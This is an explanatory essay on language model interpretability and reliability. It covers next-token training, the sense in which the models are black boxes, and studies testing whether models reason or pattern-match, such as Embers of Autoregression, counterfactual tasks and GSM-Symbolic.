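# Interpretability and reliability of language models trained to imitate human text

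## What are these models, and why are they called black boxes?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks, and people use them to answer questions, write software and, lately, prove theorems. The networks get these abilities from training, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers until the network's predictions fit a very large body of text, most of it written by people. Engineers design the training but not the steps the finished network takes to get from a question to an answer, and nobody can currently read those steps from the numbers. The models are therefore called "black boxes", a term for systems whose inputs and outputs anyone can see but whose inner workings are inaccessible or not understood.

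The philosophical worry about this concerns justification. Beisbart (2026) observes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people already base beliefs on what AI systems produce, and that it is not obvious what entitles them to. One of his examples is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its record is so good that it seems reasonable to believe its next prediction, whatever goes on inside it. Language models are a harder case because people ask them about subjects as different as contract law and chemotherapy, and a good record on one subject supports trust on another only if the model relies on the same competence for both.

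### Predicting the next token

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are whole words. Other languages need more tokens per word. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

Their running example is the unfinished phrase "So long and thanks for". From these words, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one. *Large Language Models*, a chapter from the book's draft of January 2026, gives the arithmetic for a toy vocabulary of four words. The last column below adds the loss, which training tries to make small and which is minus the natural logarithm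 of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next.

| Candidate token | Score | Probability | Loss if this token came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 2.53 |

The phrase comes from the title of a Douglas Adams novel, where the next word is "all", so the loss at this position is 0.82. If the network had given "all" a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11; at 0.01, it would have been 4.6. The training program averages the loss over a long stretch of text, calculates which small change to each number in the network would lower that average, and makes all the changes at once. It then repeats the process with more text. At each position, the program gives the network the actual preceding words, regardless of what the network would have guessed, and compares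 its prediction with the word that comes next in the text.

The loss depends only on the probability the network gave to the token that came next, not on how the network arrived at that probability. Jurafsky and Martin use "The square root of 4 is", where the missing token is "2", as one example of what prediction can teach. A network could fill that blank by working out the root or by recalling a sentence that occurs on many web pages, and the loss would be the same. Training can also favour a general method for adding, because such a method would lower the loss and no network can store every sum that might appear in a text. One therefore cannot tell from the training objective whether a given network has learned to recall answers or to calculate them.

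To produce text, a program runs the predictor in a loop. It picks a token according to the predicted probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in. In the textbook's example, "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "So long and thanks for all". The same process answers questions. If the text so far is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is likely to come next, and "Darwin" is likely to follow "Charles".

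### From predictor to reasoning model

The network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the largest models now have many trillions of parameters.

Pretraining, the stage just described, comes first. It uses mostly text from the web, along with books and Wikipedia, and developers may add machine-written text where human text runs short. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but poor at following instructions. When someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." That is a sensible continuation, since a list of exercises might well include both requests.

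Developers correct this by fine-tuning the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of written instructions and suitable responses. The loss is the same as before, but it now counts only the response's tokens. Both stages are imitation training because they reward the model for matching a given text.

In the next stage, preference alignment, people or other models compare two candidate responses, and training makes the chosen one more probable and the rejected one less so. The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In one problem from a well-known set of school mathematics exercises, a man feeds the birds half a cup of seed each morning and half a cup each afternoon through December, January and February. The correct total is 90 cups. The model writes out an attempt, a program compares the final number with 90, and the model gets a reward if they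 match. Nobody has to supply a worked solution for the model to copy. The method suits what researchers call verifiable domains, such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right.

Developers usually use this sort of reinforcement learning to make a reasoning model, which is a language model trained further to write out long intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. At first, users elicited chains of thought through prompts. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers found in 2022 that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt contained examples of written-out reasoning or just asked the model to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first model to write out its reasoning without such a prompt.

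Such a system still gets its knowledge mainly by imitation, even when it is later trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. Textbooks have only recently begun to cover this later stage. The January 2026 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's book listed three stages of training, ending with preference alignment, and the August draft added this kind of reinforcement learning as a fourth. The model learns vocabulary, facts, and the form of a proof or a legal argument in pretraining. Reinforcement learning starts from what the model can already write, so the model's first attempts at a problem resemble the worked solutions in its training text. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models are language models with more specific training and "no extra magic".

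The phrase "trained to imitate human text" is out of date as a description of how reasoning models learn to use their chain of thought. This training rewards success, and a sequence of steps that no person ever wrote can earn the reward as easily as a familiar one. Researchers disagree about how much new ability this adds. Outsiders also can't tell how a company divides its training effort between imitation and reward, because the makers of commercial models do not publish the details.

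### What is hidden, and from whom

That last difficulty comes from secrecy, the simplest sense in which a language model is a black box. Users of a closed model can type into a website or connect their own software to it, but the company keeps the parameters and the raw chain of thought to itself. OpenAI has withheld the raw chain of thought since the first reasoning models, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy. In 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry about how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane. To explain how the model had solved it, the company released a rewritten summary that two human experts had prepared with the help of another OpenAI model.

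Disclosure would solve this problem, and for open-weight models it already has, at least for their parameters. Developers publish these, so anyone with enough hardware can run the network and look inside. Much of the research on how language models work relies on open-weight models for that reason. However, every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that failures found in models, especially the smaller open ones, may not carry over to the newest commercial products.

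Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, point out that a scientist can know all the parameters of a deep network and still not understand what it does, because so many units interact that one cannot match their activity to features a person would recognise in the data. Philosophers usually start from Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition of opacity, which he developed in writing about computer simulations: a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every element of it that is relevant to knowledge. He thought simulations were opaque chiefly because they involve too many steps for anyone to follow. *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) applies the idea to practical decisions, where what matters is whether the person responsible can survey the steps in time.

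No one can work through a large language model's computation by hand. Llama 3.1 405B does roughly one multiplication per token for each of its 405 billion parameters. A person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would need almost thirteen thousand years to reproduce a single token.

Speed and size don't fully explain why these models are opaque, though. Humphreys has remarked that computers are too fast to follow. The philosopher Kathleen Creel replies, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, that even the simplest calculation on a modern machine is too fast to follow, yet we can examine it afterwards. Similarly, a program that sorts ten million names goes through more steps than anyone would want to retrace, but it puzzles no one, because a programmer can say what it does in a sentence or two.

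Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, collects the problems that scientists complain of, such as their difficulty in predicting what a model will output, and asks whether Humphreys's notion of opacity explains them. He concludes that it explains them in part, and that another part of the explanation is that researchers lack informative higher-level descriptions of these models, something between "it predicts the next token" and a list of several hundred billion numbers.

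The distinction affects how much we can hope to understand. Boge and Paul Grünke grade opacity by whether the relevant elements are merely unknown, beyond what one person could know, or beyond what anyone could know. A large language model takes too many steps for one person to know them all, and no discovery will change that. A missing description is a gap in present knowledge that someone may yet fill.

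Researchers have begun to understand some parts of language models. Most of these models are transformers, a type of network with components called attention heads, which draw information from earlier tokens when the network processes a later one. Jurafsky and Martin report that some of these heads track grammar. In a sentence about plugging "a few diversified mutual funds", one such head links the object, "funds", back to its verb, "plug". Another kind of head links "her" to an earlier "she". These findings help explain how a network handles a sentence, but they are far from explaining how thousands of such components together produce a tax opinion or a proof. Researchers could understand many of the components and still not understand the model as a whole.

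Creel distinguishes between knowing the algorithm a system follows, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened on a particular run. She adds that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that the system learns. For an open-weight language model, the learning algorithm is common knowledge, the code is public, and with patience one can record every activation, that is, every number the network computes internally while it processes an input. Only the learned algorithm, which produces the model's answers, is obscure. Humphreys thought that where opacity cannot be removed, science should stop insisting on transparency and improve its models by trial and error. Creel thinks this is premature and argues for whatever partial transparency the task requires. Her position seems better for language models, because too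 much about them is already open to inspection to justify treating them as completely opaque.

### The written rationale

A chain of thought appears to avoid all of these problems, because it is in ordinary language that anyone who can follow a textbook solution can follow. It can also affect the model's answer, since every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the tokens after it. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the model behind the unit distance proof was reasoning as a human would, and that anyone who doubted this could look at its chain of thought.

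However, a reward for the correct final answer does not depend on the lines above it. Researchers have had to test whether those lines record what actually produced the answer, and the results are cause for concern.

Whether a model's reasoning is sound is a separate question from whether anyone can check it. A network might reach its answer by an excellent method that nobody can trace, or it might write out steps that any reader can follow but that contain a mistake. Most users cannot examine the method or the steps closely, so they judge by whether the answer turns out to be right.

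## Why is a correct answer weak evidence of reasoning, and what would be stronger?

Checking a model's answers shows how often it is right but reveals little about how it reached them. Training does not necessarily favor calculation over recall, since a network that recalls an answer can have the same loss as one that calculates it. Suppose one network has memorized every two-digit sum, including "17 + 34 = 51", and another has learned to add digit by digit and carry. A third adds correctly when the numbers have three digits or fewer and otherwise produces any plausible-looking number. All three would answer every two-digit sum correctly, so testing them on those sums could not tell them apart.

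A correct answer is weak evidence of reasoning because a language model can also reach it by pattern matching, the main alternative explanation. Pattern matching means producing an answer because the problem resembles ones in the training text, whether or not the resemblance is relevant. Reasoning means reaching a conclusion through steps that follow from the content of the problem and would change if that content changed. When a problem closely resembles many others, both lead to the same answer, so more correct answers to such problems do not help distinguish them. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis.

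The working a model shows on a familiar problem is open to the same doubt as its answer, because human text contains derivations as well as answers. Textbooks, lecture notes and homework forums are full of them. A model that had learned only what derivations look like could write one in the right style, with the right answer at the end, for any problem close enough to one in its training text.

A pupil who solves twenty new integrals has probably learned to integrate, because otherwise she would have had to memorise an implausible number of them. We can't assume the same of a network trained on 15 trillion tokens, which could have memorised far more than a pupil can.

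Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who began writing programs to simulate human problem solving in the 1950s, treated a correct output as only initial evidence that a program reasoned like a person. They also asked people to think aloud while solving the same logic problems, and compared the transcripts with the steps their program took.

The underdetermination argument does not favor the view that models merely retrieve answers over the view that they calculate them. People on both sides have tried to make progress by asking what training on text could teach a network in principle.

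### The octopus and the parrot

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) uses a thought experiment to argue that training a model to imitate text cannot teach it meaning. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place.

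For a while the deception works, because most of the messages are small talk. Then the islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks her friend to build one and report back. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. It can send the kind of compliment that followed similar messages before, and she may not notice anything wrong. Finally a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can only send a reply in the right style, which doesn't help her.

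Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what a speaker uses them to convey. Current chatbots answer the bear question at length, but this does not refute the thought experiment, because the web contains plenty of advice about bears, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people chatting. The chatbots' answers show how hard it is to find a question that reveals whether a system understands meaning when its training text includes a large share of what people have published.

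The octopus argument is strongest for words like "coconut", which refer to things outside the text. It is much weaker for arithmetic, because the symbols follow rules that are visible in the text. An octopus that overheard enough sums could learn to add without knowing what the islanders were counting.

A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave this view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms combine in its training data, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. They argued that readers find the output coherent because people automatically imagine a writer with beliefs and intentions when they read a text, even if there is no writer. They also cited experiments on models of that period, such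 as Google's BERT, which had set records on tests of language understanding. When other researchers edited the test questions to remove accidental cues, they found that the models had been relying on those cues.

The phrase "stochastic parrots" soon spread beyond the paper. In *Stochastic Parrots*, a post about common misreadings, Bender (2026) points out that she and her colleagues wrote about the risks of ever larger language models in autumn 2020, when people mostly did not use them to generate text. She adds that she has never called "AI" a stochastic parrot, because she rejects "AI" as a name for any technology.

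In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, Emily Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance" (The Student Life, *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*). Read literally, this cannot be right. Ten words can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, and models reverse ten-word sentences correctly far too often for luck. More charitably, she may mean that pretraining does not reward a true statement over a false one that is equally likely to appear in text. That is correct, but it doesn't tell us how the network arrives at its answers.

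### The case that prediction requires understanding

The opposing argument starts from the same training objective. A network reaches the lowest possible loss only by giving each token the same probability as the process that produced the text. People produce text by calculating, remembering and arguing, so the best possible predictor has to track the results of those activities. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, illustrated this in 2023 with a detective novel in which the detective names the murderer on the last page. To predict that name well, a reader must have followed the plot.

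A network cannot reach the minimum loss by storing answers. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, roughly five million times the number of tokens in Llama 3.1's training text. A network that reliably predicts ten-digit sums in new text must therefore have some method that works for sums that were not in its training text. Small networks, at least, can learn such methods. The forum post *Against LLM Reductionism* cites evidence that some have learned fully general algorithms for certain kinds of addition.

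A next-token predictor can benefit from planning, although critics sometimes say it can't because it looks only one token ahead. Another forum post, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, explains that a transformer draws on what it computed at earlier tokens, so training that lowers the loss on a later token also changes what the network computes at the earlier ones. If a hard problem is coming up, the network can do better by starting work on it early, particularly at positions where the next token is easy to predict.

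The strength of the argument depends on how close training gets to the minimum loss, and at which tokens. Take a novel of 100,000 tokens with ten suspects. A network that gives each suspect a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 at the murderer's name. A network that has worked out the solution, and gives the right name a probability of 0.9, has a loss of 0.11. Averaged over the whole novel, the difference is about 0.00002 per token, and predicting commas slightly better would reduce the loss by more. So training rewards deduction, but it rewards many shallower skills more. The network is most likely to learn methods that help in many places, such as grammar and short addition.

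### What minimising the loss guarantees

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. It concerns what they call distinguishers. A distinguisher is a test that takes some preceding text and the next *k* tokens and outputs 1 or 0. It might, for instance, output 1 whenever the *k* tokens contain a false sum. To measure how well it separates a model from the training text, one takes real documents, has the model continue them from each position, and calculates the distinguisher's advantage:

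advantage = average over positions of [P(output 1 on the model's next *k* tokens) − P(output 1 on the document's next *k* tokens)]

If the false-sum test outputs 1 for 6% of the model's continuations and 1% of the real ones, its advantage is 0.05. A model is ε-indistinguishable from its training text if no distinguisher up to a given size has an advantage larger than ε in either direction.

Cao and Vempala prove that minimising the next-token loss is enough to produce such a model. Their main idea is that anyone with a successful distinguisher can use it to improve the model. If the distinguisher has an advantage of α, multiplying the probabilities of the continuations it flags by *e*^(−α) and rescaling lowers the loss by at least α²/4*k*. The corrected model needs only a slightly larger network.

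One can therefore rule out distinguishers without finding one, by training a network of some size and then a slightly larger one. If the extra capacity lowers the loss by less than ε²/(4*k*), no distinguisher of the given size has an advantage above ε, because correcting for such a distinguisher would have lowered the loss by more than that. For *k* = 10 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.00025. The loss cannot keep falling by that much at every increase in size, since it starts at a finite value and never drops below zero. A starting size picked at random from a wide enough range therefore meets the condition with probability at least 0.9.

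The required network size grows only polynomially with *k*, the size of the distinguisher and 1/ε, and it does not depend on document length. This matters because critics had argued that the small errors of a one-token-at-a-time predictor must accumulate until a long text becomes incoherent. Cao and Vempala also consider training text made up of mathematical derivations that a small network could check. They conclude that a model that minimised the loss on such text would also write correct derivations, up to *k* tokens long.

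However, a model can be indistinguishable from its training text and still get sums wrong. A model that matches its text also matches the mistakes in it. If 5% of the sums that people post online are wrong, a model that got only 1% wrong would be a worse match than one that got 5% wrong. The advantage is also an average over every position in the text. If one position in a hundred begins a piece of arithmetic, a model that got every sum wrong would give the false-sum test an advantage of only about 0.01, so at ε = 0.05 this test would not tell it apart from the training text. One can choose a smaller ε, but the bound on network size grows with 1/ε⁴, so making ε ten times smaller can mean a network ten thousand times larger.

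The most important limit for the question of reasoning is that the guarantee covers only prompts from the training distribution, meaning the problems people write down, in the proportions in which they write them. A problem altered until it no longer resembles these has almost no weight in the average, so the theorem doesn't constrain how the model answers it.

One of Cao and Vempala's examples also shows that predicting a text can be harder than producing it. A prompt might begin "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". An author can write many such sentences by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, and a distinguisher can check the result by multiplying them again. The predictor is given only the product and has to factor it, which computer scientists believe to be infeasible for large enough numbers. This is why the theorem bounds the size of the network tightly but allows its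 running time to grow exponentially. The example also qualifies the detective-novel argument, because a predictor could contain an exact model of how the author produced the text and still be unable to predict it.

The theorem's assumptions also differ from practice. Cao and Vempala assume recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and that training finds the lowest loss available at a given size, whereas real training can stop before reaching it.

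The theorem does not identify the procedure inside the network either. The network that Cao and Vempala construct in their proof calculates its probabilities by going through every possible continuation of *k* tokens and weighting each one. This is neither recall nor what a mathematician would call working out the problem, but the network would pass the same tests as one that recalled the answer or worked it out.

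### Errors that follow probability

Researchers who cannot see which procedure a model uses can still consider what mistakes each possible procedure would produce. R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist now at Yale, and four colleagues tried this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They expected autoregression, which means predicting text one token at a time, to leave traces in everything a language model does. They predicted that a model would be more accurate when the correct answer was likely text, even in tasks where likelihood has nothing to do with correctness.

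They derived this from Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of an output given an input to the reverse:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The last term, P(output), is the probability of the output as a piece of text, regardless of the question. It should make no difference when the task is to decode a cipher, because only one message fits the code and P(input | output) is zero for all the others. But a network's estimates are never that exact. It leaves some probability on a few wrong messages, and assigns more to those that look like ordinary English.

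One example is rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further on in the alphabet, so "chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network treats "punagrq" as nine times as compatible with "chanted" as with "changed", but that "changed" is fifty times as likely in that sentence. The network would then favor "changed" by fifty to nine. GPT-4 made this mistake when it decoded a message about names that "were chanted for security reasons" and gave "changed" instead of "chanted". When the researchers had replaced one word of a likely sentence with an unlikely word, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the likely sentence more often than they gave the correct answer.

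The journal version of *Embers of Autoregression* (2024) reports tests of five models on eleven tasks. For the likely answers, McCoy and colleagues used sentences from a news service. They then replaced some of the words with improbable but grammatical ones, and shuffled the result to get very unlikely answers, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" These are GPT-4's scores at the two extremes:

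| Task | Correct when the answer is likely | Correct when the answer is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. Three shift ciphers are common on the web: a shift of 13, which people use to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, 3, which Julius Caesar used, and 1, the simplest example. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages correctly for each of these three shifts and fewer than 3% for every other shift. When it failed, it often produced a famous quotation. For example, it decoded a message about a doctor of humanities who had founded a newspaper as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

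The most likely explanation for these numbers is that GPT-4 does decode letters, but unreliably, and favours common English where the decoding is uncertain. A program that shifts letters would be equally accurate whatever the message, but GPT-4's accuracy varied. A system that could only retrieve whole sentences would score close to zero on the shuffled ones, because hardly any would occur in its training text, yet GPT-4 decoded 13% of them.

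McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks and answers are harder than others for a language model, not that any is impossible. When they let GPT-4 work step by step, its scores on the ciphers rose substantially, but the same pattern remained. People also read probable sentences more easily than improbable ones, although the researchers suspect that the effect is smaller in people. The study is persuasive because the researchers used the training objective to predict that models would fail on certain tasks that look easy to a person, and then found those failures.

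Reinforcement learning did not remove the effect in o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It did much better than its predecessors, particularly on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But its accuracy at decoding shift ciphers still fell from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable.

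On several tasks, o1-preview scored so close to 100% that a difference between common and rare versions could not have shown up. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. The model had first sorted words into reverse alphabetical order about as well as into normal order, but when every word began with *i* and it had to compare later letters, it did substantially worse at the reverse order than at the normal order. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens in its hidden chain of thought for the second-letter ones.

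These models are now old, and a current one that can run code may decode any shift cipher without error. Perfect scores will remain a problem, though, because a test that a model passes every time cannot show which version of the task is harder for it, and so gives little evidence of how it does the task.

### What a better test looks like

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. As a caution, she describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof, and he was right for many different questioners. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions whose answers they did not know,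 and Hans failed. He had been responding to tiny involuntary movements that people made when he reached the right number. Testing him on more sums would not have revealed this if the questioners still knew the answers.

A language model may answer a test problem correctly because the problem or its answer was in its training data, which is called contamination. Developers can search the training text for exact matches to the test questions, but this misses paraphrases, translations and versions with different names. Outsiders cannot search the training text of a closed model at all. Writing new problems after the training data has been collected rules out exact copies, but many of the new problems will closely resemble problems in older text.

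Contamination makes a correct answer uninformative, because the model could have either retrieved the answer or worked it out. McCoy and colleagues included one task, giving the birthdays of public figures, that can only be done from memory. Accuracy on that task depended heavily on how probable the person's name was as a piece of text, while the probability of the input made little or no difference on most of their other tasks. This contrast is some evidence that the models were not doing the other tasks by looking up each input.

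A better design uses matched pairs, two versions of a problem that differ in one respect. McCoy and colleagues compared a shift of 13 with a shift of 12, which is no more complicated but over a hundred times rarer on the web. GPT-4 did better with 13. A shift of 13 gives the same result forwards and backwards, because 13 is half of 26, so a model cannot go wrong by shifting in the wrong direction. This explains little of the gap, since GPT-4 also did well with shifts of 1 and 3, which lack this property.

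Researchers can go further by testing a rule that the training text is unlikely to contain. Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the first consonants of a word to the end and adds "-ay", so "main" becomes "ainmay". McCoy and colleagues invented Boar Etruscan, which adds "-uv" instead. Anyone who can follow the rule for Pig Latin can follow this one, but GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 were all much better at putting sentences into Pig Latin than into Boar Etruscan.

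All such comparisons assume that the two versions are equally difficult for a system that reasons. This is plausible for "-ay" and "-uv" but less so for acronyms from second letters, which most people would also find slightly harder. Researchers can check this assumption by giving both versions to people and by testing separately for the abilities that both versions require. McCoy and colleagues, for instance, tested whether their models could spell the words, since a network that reads tokens might not be able to, and found that they could.

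### How much one answer is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. The next table uses invented percentages, in which a model that retrieves answers would solve 95% of familiar problems and 20% of altered ones, and a model that computes answers would solve 97% and 93%. The last column starts from even odds.

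| Result | Probability if the model retrieves | Probability if it computes | Likelihood ratio in favour of computing | Resulting probability that it computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar problem, right | 95% | 97% | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| Familiar problem, wrong | 5% | 3% | 0.60 | 37.5% |
| Altered problem, right | 20% | 93% | 4.65 | 82% |
| Altered problem, wrong | 80% | 7% | 0.09 | 8% |

A correct answer to the altered problem raises the probability that the model is reasoning by 32 percentage points, and a wrong answer lowers it by 42, whereas a correct answer to the familiar problem raises it by half a point.

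These figures depend on the assumptions behind them. If the alteration is one that people often make themselves, retrieval might succeed 70% of the time instead of 20%, and a right answer would then raise the probability that the model is computing only to 57%. If the alteration makes the problem harder for everyone, so that a model that computes gets only half the altered problems right, a wrong answer would lower the probability to 38% instead of 8%. Much of the disagreement about altered problems is in effect about these numbers. The calculation also leaves out mixtures of retrieval and computation, which GPT-4 seems to use on ciphers.

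Asking many questions does little to make up for a weak test. Even if the answers to a hundred familiar problems were independent and all correct, their combined likelihood ratio would be only about 8, whereas correct answers to two altered problems would give a ratio of nearly 22. But the hundred answers are not independent, because a model that has memorised how to solve one problem about two trains will probably solve all the others that differ only in the names of the cities.

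Correct answers to altered problems may not be independent either. If they were, ten of them would favor computation over retrieval by a ratio of nearly five million. But suppose a model that retrieves has a 20% chance on each problem because there is one chance in ten that its training text covers this particular kind of alteration. If the text covers it, the model gets all ten right. Otherwise it gets about one in nine right. The probability that it gets all ten right is then about 10%, against 48% for a model that computes, so the ratio is just under five. Nine of the ten problems add almost nothing to the evidence. They would add far more if each problem were altered in a different way.

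## Do models still solve a familiar problem once it has been changed?

A perturbation test changes a known problem in a controlled way and compares a model's performance on the two versions. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered eleven tasks and gave them to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, then among the leading models. Each altered task kept the same general method but changed a convention that people usually take for granted.

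Wu and colleagues changed the base used for addition. In base 9, for example, 27 + 35 is 63, because seven and five make one nine with three left over, so one writes 3 and carries 1. The method is the same as in base 10, except that one carries at nine instead of ten. For chess, they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops and asked whether a four-move opening was legal. Moving a knight to f3, one of the most common first moves, is then illegal because neither of White's knights can reach that square. They also asked where to put the fingers for a chord on a guitar with one or two strings retuned, and they invented a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero.

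The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. They did no better than guessing on the altered chess openings, according to MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024).

A model might fail such a test because it ignored the new rule, even if it could have applied it. Wu and colleagues therefore also asked much easier questions whose answers differ under the old and new rules, such as which number follows a given one. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20, not 19. A model that answers these questions correctly is at least not ignoring the new rule.

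The researchers concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only for the usual version. GPT-4's results on ciphers fit this conclusion, since it decoded common shifts far better than rare ones. People would also be slower and less accurate in base 9 at first, so a drop in accuracy alone does not distinguish models from people. MIT says human chess players should be able to judge the altered openings given enough time, which is plausible, but it cites no experiment on people.

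### New names and numbers

A year later, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested a much smaller change. It turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics exercises, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. One template is about a cook who peels food and then sautés it. In one version, Claire peels 8 clams a minute and sautés 40 in 12 minutes. For 160 clams, she needs 160/8 = 20 minutes of peeling and (160/40) × 12 = 48 minutes of sautéing, or 68 minutes in all. The template allows only totals for which both divisions give whole numbers.

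Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 variants of each problem and tested 25 models on them. All variants of a problem need the same steps, but the models' scores varied from one set of variants to another. Google's Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set of 100 variants than on its worst. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was near the top of the range of scores on the variants. Changing only the names made little difference, while changing the numbers lowered scores more. GPT-4o's score hardly dropped.

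In a separate test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. For Claire's problem, the clause might mention that ten of the clams were smaller than the rest. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and putting several solved examples of the same question in the prompt did not fix this. They hypothesized that the models of the time could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated solution steps from their training data.

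The claim about names and numbers has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that part of the study on 20 of the open-weight models. Because the fifty variants of one problem are not independent evidence, they used a regression that gives each template its own level of difficulty. They estimated the uncertainty by refitting the regression 2,000 times to randomly redrawn sets of templates. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. That count is not corrected for the number of models tested, and 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive by chance.

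They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. To measure the effect, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem:

number load = log₁₀(n₁) + log₁₀(n₂) + …

Claire's numbers (8, 40, 12 and 160) give a number load of 5.8, while 6, 30, 10 and 90 would give 5.2. Once the regression accounted for number load, the effect of the change was no longer statistically significant for four of the eight models.

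This makes the agreement among the 25 models in the original study weaker evidence of memorization, because they all answered the same 100 original problems. If those problems happened to have easier numbers, nearly every model would do slightly worse on the variants, whether or not it had memorized anything.

The eight models also seem to have failed for different reasons. Microsoft's phi-2 did worse on the variants when it had to do the arithmetic itself, but not when it wrote a short program for a computer to run, so it could apparently set up the solution but then miscalculated. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B did worse only with the original style of prompt, and Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

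A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, since 100 original problems are a small sample. The re-evaluation covered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and left out the four OpenAI models. It also did not retest the effect of adding an irrelevant clause, which had caused the largest drops.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 problems, using seven kinds of change at five levels each. One kind adds irrelevant but plausible sentences. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, scored 98% on the original problems and 97% with the extra sentences, on a measure that gives more weight to heavily changed problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 94%, but GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68%. The results suggest that the weakness is far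 from universal among later models, though this is not a direct retest, because these sentences may be easier to ignore than a clause written to look relevant.

Testing on random variants can also make a model look more robust than it is. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched the templates for the variants hardest for a given model. They measured the distance between the model's internal activity on a variant and its activity on variants it had solved, then changed one blank at a time to increase that distance. Performance dropped up to five times as much as it did with random variants.

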